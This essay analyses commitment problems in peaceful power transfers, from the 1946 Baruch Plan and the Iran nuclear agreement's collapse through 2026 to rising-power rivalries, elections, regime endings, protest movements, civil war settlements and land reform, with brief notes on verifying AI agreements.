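The consultants had not wanted to set out stages for transferring control to the Authority, because a schedule would imply that they distrusted the Soviet Union, but Acheson's committee insisted. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept a large army, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. The final report put a survey of the world's uranium near the beginning of the sequence and did not say when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch kept this order. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States would eliminate its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

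Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. A treaty would ban atomic weapons, and their owners would destroy them within three months. The countries would then work out a system of control. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

Each side had good reason not to go first. If the Americans destroyed their bombs first, they would have to rely on a Soviet promise to accept inspectors later, with nothing left to offer in return. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. If the Soviets let in the surveyors first, the Americans could halt the process at the next stage and keep both their bombs and a map of Soviet mines and factories. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained to Truman that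 Baruch was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards, their uranium resources and their scientific progress, before the Americans decided whether to continue.

Even if fully carried out, the Baruch Plan would also have left the United States with some of its advantage, because the American concession was easier to reverse than the Soviet one. The United States could rebuild bombs it had dismantled, but the Soviet Union could not take back what it had revealed about the location of its mines. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, adds that if the system had collapsed, the United States would probably have won the race to rearm, because only its scientists and engineers had built a bomb before.

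The usual remedy is to divide the exchange into small steps that both sides take at the same time, as the navies did when they scrapped their ships. An earlier State Department plan, from December 1945, partly did this by letting one stage begin before the previous one had finished. But the steps were hard to make small. The United States had only 13 bombs even at the end of 1947, and the number was secret. Trading a few bombs for each Soviet region surveyed would have shown Moscow how weak the American monopoly was. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have given it a list of Soviet targets.

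At the end of December 1946 the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it never passed. The talks continued without result until November 1949. By then they mattered much less, because the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb that August.

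### The case for preventive war

Moscow's fear of giving away targets was reasonable, because some prominent people in the United States and Britain wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Several senior American air force generals favoured using force. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed that the United States give the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its nuclear facilities attacked with atomic bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. Someone who heard him speak remembered him arguing for an attack, on the grounds that the two powers were bound to fight eventually and that the war would be far worse if both had bombs.

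The bargaining models predict that a declining side will find this argument for preventive war attractive. No president adopted the idea, but Gentile, a military historian, found that it became widespread and influenced planning, although leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against the American ideal of never striking first.

The Office of Net Assessment's study argues that moral aversion to starting a war was probably the most important reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it had an atomic monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe give more weight to practical obstacles. The public was tired of war, the air force had few bombs and did not know where the important targets were, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. A committee reporting to the American military chiefs concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities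 would not defeat the Soviet Union. Many officials also saw no need to hurry, and one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

These practical obstacles explain the early years well. A preventive war makes sense only if it prevents the shift in power, and in 1947 the United States could not have been confident of destroying a programme it could barely locate. The obstacles explain less about 1950, when the American arsenal was much larger and public support for preventive war was growing. By then the Soviets also had atomic bombs, but probably very few. Acheson, now secretary of state, was among those who objected to preventive war.

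### Would better terms have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail. The order of steps favoured one side, neither government much wanted a deal, and American policymaking was confused. They doubt better policymaking alone would have saved it. Success would have needed a much larger change, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two sides being roughly equal in strength.

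Zaidi and Dafoe still draw lessons for other powerful technologies, including AI. A proposal that would normally seem naive can become official policy after a shock as great as Hiroshima. Hard-headed politicians may support the proposal, and their support may be essential, but they can drop it as soon as it requires a real sacrifice. Domestic quarrels can also distort it, as when Truman chose his negotiator largely to please Congress. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that this is a single case, so it is better evidence of how such talks can go wrong than of how often they will.

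A blunter explanation is that Stalin wanted the bomb in any case, so no terms acceptable to the Americans could have worked. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, notes that he ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In November 1946 Stalin approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal, but his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had suggested it because the Americans were criticising its absence. The Soviets later accepted periodic visits to declared plants but proposed almost nothing for finding secret ones.

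Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. He added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. If Stalin wanted a bomb partly because he did not believe the American promise, the commitment problem was one cause of his determination. Wu, writing long before historians could see the Soviet files, blamed the Americans for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviets needed.

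The files make the blunter explanation more likely, but the United States never tested it. It could have offered to stop making bombs while the talks continued. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, attacked the plan for letting American bomb production continue through most of the transition. With so few bombs in the stockpile, a pause would have weakened the United States militarily, but the Americans could have ended it at any time. If Stalin had still refused to change his position, they would have learned something about his aims.

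### Ships, fissile material and software

The naval powers could watch one another's shipyards from outside. The atomic negotiators dealt with material that also had civilian uses and that a government could process in secret. Software is even harder to limit, because a government or company that hands over a program can keep an identical copy.

| | Battleships | Fissile material | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
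| What others can count | Hulls, guns and, less reliably, tonnage | Mines, plants and quantities of uranium and plutonium | Declared copies only |
| Civilian use | None | Power and medicine, using many of the same plants | Often the same program |
| Time to rearm | About three years for a new ship | About a year after seizing a plant, by the 1946 estimate | Almost none, if someone has kept a copy |
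| Where inspectors must go | Almost nowhere | Declared plants and any suspected secret site | Computers that also hold commercial and military secrets |

Inspection also carries different risks for battleships, uranium and AI. A foreign officer who counts battleships learns little that would help him sink them, while a uranium surveyor learns which sites to attack. Someone with full access to an AI system's files could steal the system itself, so its owner has even more reason to keep inspectors out.

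Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences that make AI harder to control than the bomb was. Private companies build most of it, it already has great economic value in many countries, and its dangers are less obvious than a destroyed city. They add that extra nuclear weapons bring little strategic value once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas nobody has identified a similar ceiling for AI. Without such a ceiling, a deal that is fair today could soon need renegotiating, and each side would know this before signing. Because model files are hard to count, proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly concern the specialised chips and large data centres that the most capable systems need.

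## The Iranian nuclear agreement and its collapse, 2013–2026

The atomic talks of 1946 ended before inspectors had visited any plants, but in July 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its uranium industry and close inspection in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again in February 2026, both times only days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. The second attack started a war that had not ended by early December.

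Iran was the rising power in this bargain. A country that could build a bomb within weeks is dangerous to attack even if it never builds one, so Israel and the United States stood to lose much of their military leverage over Iran as its nuclear programme advanced.

### How the agreement bought time

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Centrifuges enrich uranium by removing the other atoms. A plant has to remove about 809 of every thousand atoms to reach 3.67% uranium-235, which is enough for a power station. It has to remove 988 to reach 60% and 992 to reach the 90% normally used in bombs, so a plant that has reached 60% has already done nearly all the work of reaching 90%.

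By 2013 Iran was enriching uranium to 20%, had about 19,000 centrifuges and could have made enough material for one bomb in two or three months. That November it reached an interim deal with the six powers. Iran stopped enriching above 5%, diluted its 20% uranium or converted it to other forms, and installed no more centrifuges. In return it got about $7 billion in sanctions relief, much of it Iran's own money frozen abroad. The deal let the six powers negotiate without Iran getting closer to a bomb every month. The diplomats meant the interim deal to last six months, but extended it until they finished the full agreement in July 2015.

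| | Limit agreed in 2015 | Length of the limit | Position in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 15 years | 60% |
| Enriched uranium held | 203 kg | 15 years | 9,248 kg |
| Installed centrifuges | 6,104 | 10 years | About 20,000, many of faster types |
| Enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | None | 15 years | Main source of 60% uranium |
| Inspectors' view of centrifuge workshops | Continuous | 20 years | None since February 2021 |
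| Time to make material for one bomb | At least a year | 10 years | About a week |

Most of the figures for May 2025 come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists 117 installed groups of centrifuges at the two main plants, or roughly 20,000 machines. The one-week figure follows American intelligence estimates.

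The negotiators chose the limits so that Iran would need a year to produce a bomb's worth of material if it broke the agreement. Inspectors would notice long before then, giving other governments time to respond. Oppenheimer's board had counted on a similar margin in 1946.

They also found a way around the veto that had troubled Baruch. If a party complained that Iran was cheating, the UN's old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. The agreement had no comparable penalty for a government that broke its promise to lift sanctions. Iran's only real remedy then was to stop complying as well.

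The agreement slowed Iran's rise without settling how far it could eventually go. Iran kept its engineers and could test a few better centrifuges. The cap on centrifuges would have lapsed in January 2026, and the caps on enrichment and the stockpile in January 2031. President Barack Obama acknowledged in 2015 that after about thirteen years, the time Iran needed to produce enough material for a bomb might shrink almost to zero. In Powell's terms, the negotiators made each year's shift in power small but left the total large. Krainin's work shows that a slow, persistent shift can still end in war. Supporters hoped that fifteen years of trade and inspection would change what the two sides wanted.

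### The American withdrawal

Obama made the agreement on his own authority, because two-thirds of the Senate would never have approved it as a treaty. In March 2015 forty-seven Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel it at once. President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected, among other things, that it did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supported. Iran was complying at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), and official reports continued to confirm this until July 2019.

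Iran then exceeded the limits step by step, citing a paragraph in which it had reserved the right to stop performing its commitments if sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany rejected this argument, although the United States accepted that the text allowed Iran to do this. Iran ended the extra inspections in February 2021, began enriching to 60% that April and removed the IAEA's cameras in June 2022. It could have reversed most of these steps, so each one added pressure for sanctions relief and gave Iran something to trade away. When President Joe Biden tried to revive the agreement, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again. Biden could not give one, and the talks ended without an agreement.

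### Two attacks in the middle of negotiations

In March 2025 Trump, now in his second term, sent Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, a letter with a two-month deadline. Omani mediators carried messages between the delegations through five rounds of talks (Ebrahim and Salem, 2026, *Trump confirms more talks with Iran as Tehran stands firm*). This time there was no agreed freeze, and Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew by 133.8 kg between February and mid-May, to 408.6 kg, DW reported. The IAEA considers about 42 kg enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran added enough for about three bombs as the talks were getting under way.

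Fortune (2025) reported that Oman's foreign minister brought an American proposal to Tehran on 31 May. The United States and Iran were discussing limits on the nuclear programme in exchange for an end to some sanctions. They disagreed mainly over an American demand that Iran give up enrichment on its own soil, according to Reuters' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative*. An Iranian news outlet had reported that Iran was offering to return to 3.67% enrichment for a time if it could sell oil and recover frozen money, and later to give up high enrichment permanently and restore full inspections. As far as the public record shows, the two sides disagreed over whether Iran could keep a small enrichment programme or have none.

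On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, two days before the sixth round of nuclear talks was due, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The fighting lasted twelve days and killed more than a thousand people in Iran and about thirty in Israel.

That August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions. Their power to do so would have expired on 18 October. States are tempted to use a power before it expires, much as they are tempted to use a military advantage before it shrinks.

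Talks resumed on 6 February 2026, after Iranian security forces had violently suppressed mass protests and while American forces were gathering in the region. Trump wanted Iran to end all enrichment and make concessions on missiles and armed groups, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). Iran would discuss only the nuclear programme. Reuters reported that Iran was considering sending half of its highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest, in return for an end to sanctions and recognition of its right to enrich. After the Geneva round on 26 February, the Omani mediator spoke of significant progress and said technical talks would follow in Vienna the next week. Iranian state television reported that Tehran would keep enriching and would not send its uranium abroad. It is hard to tell which report reflected Iran's real offer. On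 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei.

A ceasefire began on 8 April. In mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. It gave them until 17 August to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions. American officials said the negotiators had narrowed the nuclear questions to four, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran nuclear deal reportedly saw progress before recent strikes*. But Iran attacked merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and the deadline passed without a deal.

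On 12 November Trump declared that the United States did not need an agreement with Iran (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). Five days later an American aircraft struck a missile site on an Iranian island, and Iran launched drones at Bahrain (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). Iran has offered to reopen the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours if Washington meets seven conditions, which include ending its naval blockade, withdrawing its forces from the areas around Iran, paying compensation and lifting sanctions (Shafaq News, *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). On 5 December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the June memorandum could still serve as a basis for talks.

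The strait has changed the negotiations by giving Iran leverage that doesn't depend on uranium. An Iranian naval commander quoted in Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) put traffic at five or six ships a day, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war. Iran's plan leaves a final agreement to later talks.

### Power shifts that governments choose

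Debs and Monteiro (*Known Unknowns*, 2014) point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military programmes that a government decides to start, rather than from economic growth. If a rival can see such a programme clearly, it can threaten to attack, so the government never starts and peace holds. War becomes possible when the programme might escape notice. The government may gamble on producing a weapon before anyone can react, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without proof.

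Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret bomb would harm the rival ten times as much as carrying out a preventive attack would. The rival then does better to attack whenever it puts the chance of a secret programme above 10%. Say it starts at 30%. If inspectors who would catch nine in ten secret programmes find nothing, the chance falls to about 4%, and the rival waits. If the inspectors would catch only half, it falls to about 18%, and the rival attacks. If an attack would do the rival only a thirtieth of the harm a bomb would, the rival attacks even after the better inspectors find nothing, and about 96% of those attacks hit a country with no secret programme.

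Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude from their model that more effective preventive wars are more likely to strike states that are not arming. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) applies the theory to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, where no active nuclear weapons programme was found. David Lake, a political scientist who debated them, puts more weight on leaders' biased reading of the evidence, which a model of rational governments leaves out.

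Iran certainly chose to increase its nuclear capability. In December 2024, for example, operators at Fordow began feeding uranium enriched to 20%, instead of 5%, into the centrifuges that made 60% material. Output rose to more than 34 kg a month, enough for one bomb about every five weeks.

Rivals' poor information about such programmes explains June 2025 less well. IAEA inspectors checked Fordow on 28 May, sixteen days before Israel attacked, and knew how many centrifuges were running and what was being fed into them. An Iranian deputy foreign minister, quoted by UNB, said that 493 of the agency's 682 inspections in 32 countries had taken place in Iran. Under the theory, the threat of attack should have deterred a programme this visible, but Iran had enriched uranium to 60% for four years. Iran may have thought it was safe as long as it stopped short of a weapon, or it may have wanted something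 to trade for sanctions relief.

The threat had also grown more serious. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter an attack, and damaged Iran's air defences. Israel could then expect to suffer less in a war, which makes war more likely under both Powell's condition and Debs and Monteiro's model. This explains the timing better than any new discovery about the programme.

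Still, inspectors had lost track of centrifuge production in 2021, and the IAEA wrote that it would never be able to restore that knowledge. Fordow needed only about 350 of its better centrifuges to enrich uranium from 20% to 60%, so a small secret hall could have done the same if Iran also had uncounted uranium. In June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The Arms Control Association reports that inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked.

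The bombing then made Iran's programme much harder to monitor. Inspectors had visited almost daily before June 2025, but in November 2026 they could not say where 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. With so little information, governments can easily overestimate the threat. In February 2026 Steve Witkoff, the chief American negotiator, said Iran was probably a week away from bomb-making material. A month later, with the war under way, the American director of national intelligence testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment since the 2025 strikes. The second attack therefore looks more like the war Debs and Monteiro describe than the first does, although the missing stockpile was a real danger.

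Iran also has less reason to let inspectors back in. Both attacks followed critical IAEA findings, and Iran accuses its enemies of using inspections as legal cover for military strikes. Soviet officials had similar fears about the survey of their uranium mines. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*), but the referral gives Iran little reason to feel safer about admitting inspectors.

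### Which explanation fits best?

The best explanation for the end of the 2015 agreement is that one government could not bind the next. Iran was keeping its side when a new US president withdrew. Ratifying the agreement as a treaty would have made withdrawal politically harder but still possible, as President George W. Bush had shown by leaving a missile-defence treaty with Russia in 2002. The US withdrawal from the 2015 agreement also gave Iran reason to demand more in advance for a second deal. But one government's inability to bind the next does not explain why the United States and Israel chose to bomb Iran in the middle of talks.

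Critics of the agreement have a serious objection to its expiry dates, but those dates do not explain the collapse well. The critics argue that sanctions relief would have made Iran richer and that, once the limits expired, it could have legally built a large enrichment industry. But a side that expects to lose relative power when limits expire in 2031 should keep them until shortly before then. The United States gave them up almost thirteen years early, and Iran was enriching uranium to 60% in 2021, a decade before the cap on enrichment was due to lapse. Trump seems to have expected sanctions to force Iran to accept stricter terms, but they did not.

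Others think no agreement could have been safe because Iran was hiding its intentions. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three secret sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s (Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025)). The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, identifies this as Iran's crash programme to build a bomb, and notes that material or equipment from it is still missing. Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna replied in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that nobody had found evidence of diversion to military purposes. Iran's past deception gave its rivals good reason to want inspections, but it is weaker evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb in 2025, when the IAEA had no credible sign that such a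 programme was still running.

Israel and the United States may also have wanted more than an end to the nuclear programme. In 2026 American demands also covered missiles and armed groups, and officials gave several reasons for the war. The attackers killed Iran's supreme leader and Ali Larijani, an important figure in the negotiations. If the aim was to weaken or replace the government, no offer on uranium would have been enough. This explanation is more convincing for 2026 than for June 2025, when the dispute over enrichment was still central, though even then Israel attacked Iran's military leadership. Israel had not signed the 2015 agreement and had no seat in the later talks, but it could start a war alone. An American promise of peace therefore gave Iran little security unless the United States could also restrain Israel.

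## How often power has changed hands peacefully

Famous cases such as South Africa's settlement and the Iranian agreement are a poor guide to how often power changes hands peacefully. To measure that, researchers have to list every case of one kind and record how each ended, as they have done for rival great powers, elections, dictatorships, protest movements and civil wars. Their results depend heavily on what they counted as a case and as peace.

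### Rising and ruling states

Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and his research group produced the best-known count, the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*. It lists sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The four exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States around 1900, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990.

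Allison's group collected rivalries from general histories and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* defines war as fighting that kills at least 1,000 people in a year, but notes that there is no agreed measure of national power. It also argues that selection bias does not arise, because the group tried to include every case since 1500. That is true only if the list is complete, and the group was still asking readers to suggest more cases. Histories of great powers focus on wars, so any rivalries the group missed were probably more peaceful than those it found. Adding eight overlooked peaceful cases would lower the share ending in war from 75% to 50%.

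Researchers at New York University who re-examined Allison's project objected that it never formally defines "rising" and "ruling". This matters for the First World War, which Allison lists as a contest between a rising Germany and a ruling Britain, although his case file also describes German fear of Russia. In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), which discusses Steve Chan's book-length critique of Allison, the reviewer Jack Levy sees Germany in 1914 much as Fearon does, as a declining power worried mainly about Russia. On Levy's reading, the case still counts as a war, but one that a declining power started.

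The list also mixes wars that transferred power with wars that did not. England fought the Dutch Republic at sea several times between 1652 and 1674, for instance, and the Dutch remained dominant. The sample is also so small that, even if the cases were independent, 12 wars in 16 would be compatible with an underlying rate of war anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The cases are not independent, since the Habsburgs alone appear in three.

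A. F. K. Organski made a narrower claim than Allison's when he introduced power transition theory in 1958. He argued that war is likely only when a challenger approaches the strength of the dominant state and is also dissatisfied with the international order. Researchers have struggled to test this because they need to measure dissatisfaction without looking at whether war broke out. They have tried comparing countries' alliances and the interest rates governments pay, but Levy reports that every attempt has met substantial objections.

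They also disagree about timing. Organski thought the challenger attacked before overtaking its rival. He and Jacek Kugler later concluded that it attacked afterwards, but according to some more recent work, the danger is greater before the challenger overtakes. An early attack by the challenger is puzzling under the bargaining models, since a rising side normally does better by waiting.

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) offers a reason why a weak but rising state might fight rather than wait until it is stronger. A dominant state can restrict a weaker one's access to resources and take part of what it produces, through tariffs for example, and cannot credibly promise to stop. The weaker state therefore invests less than it otherwise would. If it would lose more from the missed growth than from a war, fighting can make sense. Monteiro and Debs apply the argument to Germany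 and Japan in the Second World War.

Monteiro and Debs also say that large, rapid economic shifts of power are "exceedingly rare", citing their earlier work on arms programmes. If they are right, history has many slow economic rises and hardly any fast ones. Allison's rivalries mostly developed over decades, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if one country pulled ahead economically in three years.

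### Britain makes way for the United States

In the standard peaceful case, between Britain and the United States, the causes developed slowly but the concessions came fairly quickly. The American economy overtook Britain's in the early 1870s. In 1895 the United States insisted that Britain submit its border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and fear of war caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, warned his finance minister in January 1896 that a war with America in the fairly near future had become "something more than a possibility".

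Britain agreed to arbitrate its land dispute with Venezuela, and in 1899 a tribunal with no Venezuelan members gave Britain most of the land. In 1901 Britain accepted that the United States could alone build and control a canal across Central America. In 1903 it accepted a border between Alaska and Canada that favoured the Americans. The historian Anne Orde, quoted by the Belfer Center, writes that by the end of that year Britain had accepted American supremacy from Venezuela to Alaska and received nothing in return.

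British leaders did think about using force against the United States. Salisbury regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced the United States to a manageable size. By 1904 the head of the navy thought Britain would be overwhelmingly defeated in a war with the United States and that preparing for one was a waste of time. Britain had no possible ally in the western hemisphere and faced more dangerous rivals closer to home, above all Germany.

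Britain could also make these concessions and keep its empire, because the United States mostly wanted a larger place in a trading system that Britain had built. Levy thinks this makes the case consistent with power transition theory but a problem for Allison's argument. The case is weaker evidence about a rising power that wants to replace the system, or one whose demands extend to the declining power's own territory. American expansion in these years was not entirely peaceful, since the United States went to war with Spain in 1898 and then fought for years to subdue the Philippines.

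### Governments that lose and leave

Elections are the most routine way to transfer power, but for most of modern history they rarely did. Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, examined about 3,000 elections held since 1788. By 2008, there were still sixty-eight countries, including China and Russia, where power had never passed peacefully from one party to another after an election.

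Countries take longest to reach their first peaceful handover. In periods without a coup, civil war or similar breakdown, they took nine elections on average to reach the first, 3.4 more to reach the second and another 2.3 to reach the third. With an election every four years, the first would take about 36 years, and the third would come about nine years after the second. Przeworski's explanation is that a government that has never seen a loser survive does not know what will happen to it if it loses. Once one government has left office and its members have stayed free, the next has less to fear.

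Some of this acceleration probably occurs because countries prone to coups often don't reach a second handover. Countries used to peaceful handovers can also stop having them, as when Chile's elections broke down in 1973 after five handovers and Italy's in 1922 after six. And an ordinary election that replaces one party with another transfers much less power than South Africa's did in 1994, because the losers can expect another chance within a few years.

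Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They defined a regime by the group that leaders come from and answer to, so replacing one dictator with another from the same group does not count as an ending. For each ending, they recorded how it happened and whether it killed no one, 1 to 25 people, 26 to 1,000, or more than 1,000.

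Most regimes ended without deaths, but not necessarily by agreement, since a coup can take power by force without killing anyone. Geddes and colleagues therefore also separated coerced endings (coups, uprisings, rebellions and invasions) from elections and rule changes made by insiders. Democracy followed nearly three-quarters of the uncoerced endings and fewer than one in five of the coerced ones. This comparison does not adjust for differences between the countries, so the conditions that let a regime end without coercion may also help democracy.

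How a regime ended depended heavily on its type. More than 80% of regimes built around one man ended through coercion, as did more than 60% of those run by a dominant party. Regimes in which the officer corps ruled collectively more often ended without coercion. After giving up power, officers can return to military duty and a party can contest the next election, but a personal ruler usually has no similar option.

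What happened to leaders after they lost power fits this explanation. When democracy followed the fall of a regime, 60% of ousted leaders avoided death, prison and exile, compared with 27% when a new autocracy took over. Under democracy, the chance of escaping all three was 36% for personal rulers and 80% for leaders of party regimes. South Africa's amnesty and job guarantees were an attempt to lower this risk.

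*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* covers more than 2,000 regimes and finds that they most often ended through coups or changes guided by the rulers themselves. Rulers may not have wanted the changes they guided. Deliberate choices to share power seem to explain at most about a third of the democratisations since 1800. In most of the others, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and blundered. Poland's Communists, for instance, called an election they expected to win.

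### Campaigns from below

Rulers often start bargaining because a mass movement has made it hard for them to govern. The political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 armed and unarmed movements, according to the Weatherhead Center's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth extended the count to 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that aimed to remove a national leadership or win independence. Chenoweth counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak.

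| Campaigns that had ended | Succeeded | Limited success | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 51% | 16% | 33% |
| Violent | 26% | 12% | 61% |

"Nonviolent" describes what the protesters did, not how many people died. In 2011, Syria's government used military force against a largely unarmed movement, and a civil war followed.

Success has since become rarer. About 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but after 2010 fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and 8% of violent ones did. Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010, and recent campaigns have relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes. Governments may also have learned to infiltrate and divide their opponents. According to Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, about 90% of movements that demand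 democracy have been defeated since 2010.

The advantage of nonviolence is disputed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) reanalyses the evidence in Chenoweth and Stephan's book. It reports that the book misstated some results in its own favour, and that modest changes to the statistical models alter the findings. It concludes that the data give no clear basis for a large advantage, but not that nonviolence backfires. The raw percentages in the table still stand, but people choose their methods partly based on what they think will work. A movement facing a government that might give way has less reason to take up arms, so its success may be due more to the government than to the method.

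### Civil wars and outside guarantees

Agreement becomes much harder once a civil war has begun. Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) found that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 20% of civil wars. A lack of talks does not explain the difference, since 17 of her 41 civil wars reached formal negotiations but only eight of those produced a lasting settlement.

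Walter attributed the failure of civil war talks to a commitment problem. Unlike two warring states, the sides in a civil war have to merge or disband their armies to make peace, and whichever does so first is vulnerable to the other. According to Walter, talks always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms and usually failed when none did, whatever the parties' aims or ethnicity. An enforcer helps most while the fighters are disarming, and may be able to leave once the two sides share a working government.

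The word "always" is based on a handful of wars. Outsiders might also prefer to guarantee settlements that would have held anyway, which would make their help look more effective than it was. Virginia Page Fortna's later work on peacekeeping suggests otherwise. She found that peacekeepers tended to go to the harder cases and that peace lasted longer where they went.

A guarantor can also fail to keep its promise. United Nations troops were in Rwanda to oversee the 1993 power-sharing agreement when extremists began the genocide in April 1994, and the Security Council responded by withdrawing most of the troops. South Africa negotiated its transition without an outside guarantor, but its state and courts kept working throughout.

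### Does wealth ever move peacefully?

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in economic inequality have nearly always come from one of four violent shocks. Wars that mobilise whole societies bring heavy taxes, inflation and destruction. Revolutionaries confiscate property. When states collapse, the rich lose the offices and protection that made them rich. Plagues kill so many workers that wages rise and land loses value. In wartime Japan, he reports, the share of income going to the richest 1% fell from 19.9% in 1938 to 6.4% in 1945.

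South Africa fits the thesis that large transfers of wealth rarely happen without violence, since political power changed hands there but most wealth did not. British emancipation also fits in one respect, because compensation protected the slaveholders' fortunes. The land reforms in Japan and Taiwan are a better test, because both transferred a great deal of property within a few years, with little violence during the reforms.

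| | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland moved | About a third | About a quarter, including land the state already owned |
| Main years | 1947–1950 | 1949–1953 |
| What landlords could keep | About one hectare of rented land, or none if they lived elsewhere | About three hectares of average rice land |
| Compensation | Long-term bonds at a fixed price | 2.5 times the yearly main crop: 70% in bonds payable in crops, 30% in shares of state companies |
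| Who imposed it | The Japanese government, on American orders | The Nationalist Party, which had come from mainland China |

In Japan, the share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46% before the land reform to about 10% afterwards. Inflation made the bonds that landlords received for their land almost worthless, so the reform was close to confiscation. Taiwan's landlords did better because their bonds were payable in rice and sweet potatoes and so kept their value, although many landlords sold their company shares cheaply.

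Landlords could not block land reform in either Japan or Taiwan. In 1945, Japanese officials drafted a reform that would have let landlords keep about five hectares. The American occupation authorities rejected it as too weak, and parliament passed a much stricter law in October 1946. In Taiwan, the Nationalists owned little land and owed nothing to the landlords. Their troops had killed thousands of Taiwanese, including many prominent people, after an uprising in 1947, so few landlords dared to resist. The party had just lost the mainland to Communists who promised peasants land, and it wanted to avoid losing Taiwan the same way. It had done far less to reform land ownership on the mainland, where its supporters included many landlords.

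Michael Albertus studied land reform across many countries and found that large redistribution has usually happened under autocrats who had broken with the landowners and faced few institutions able to block them.

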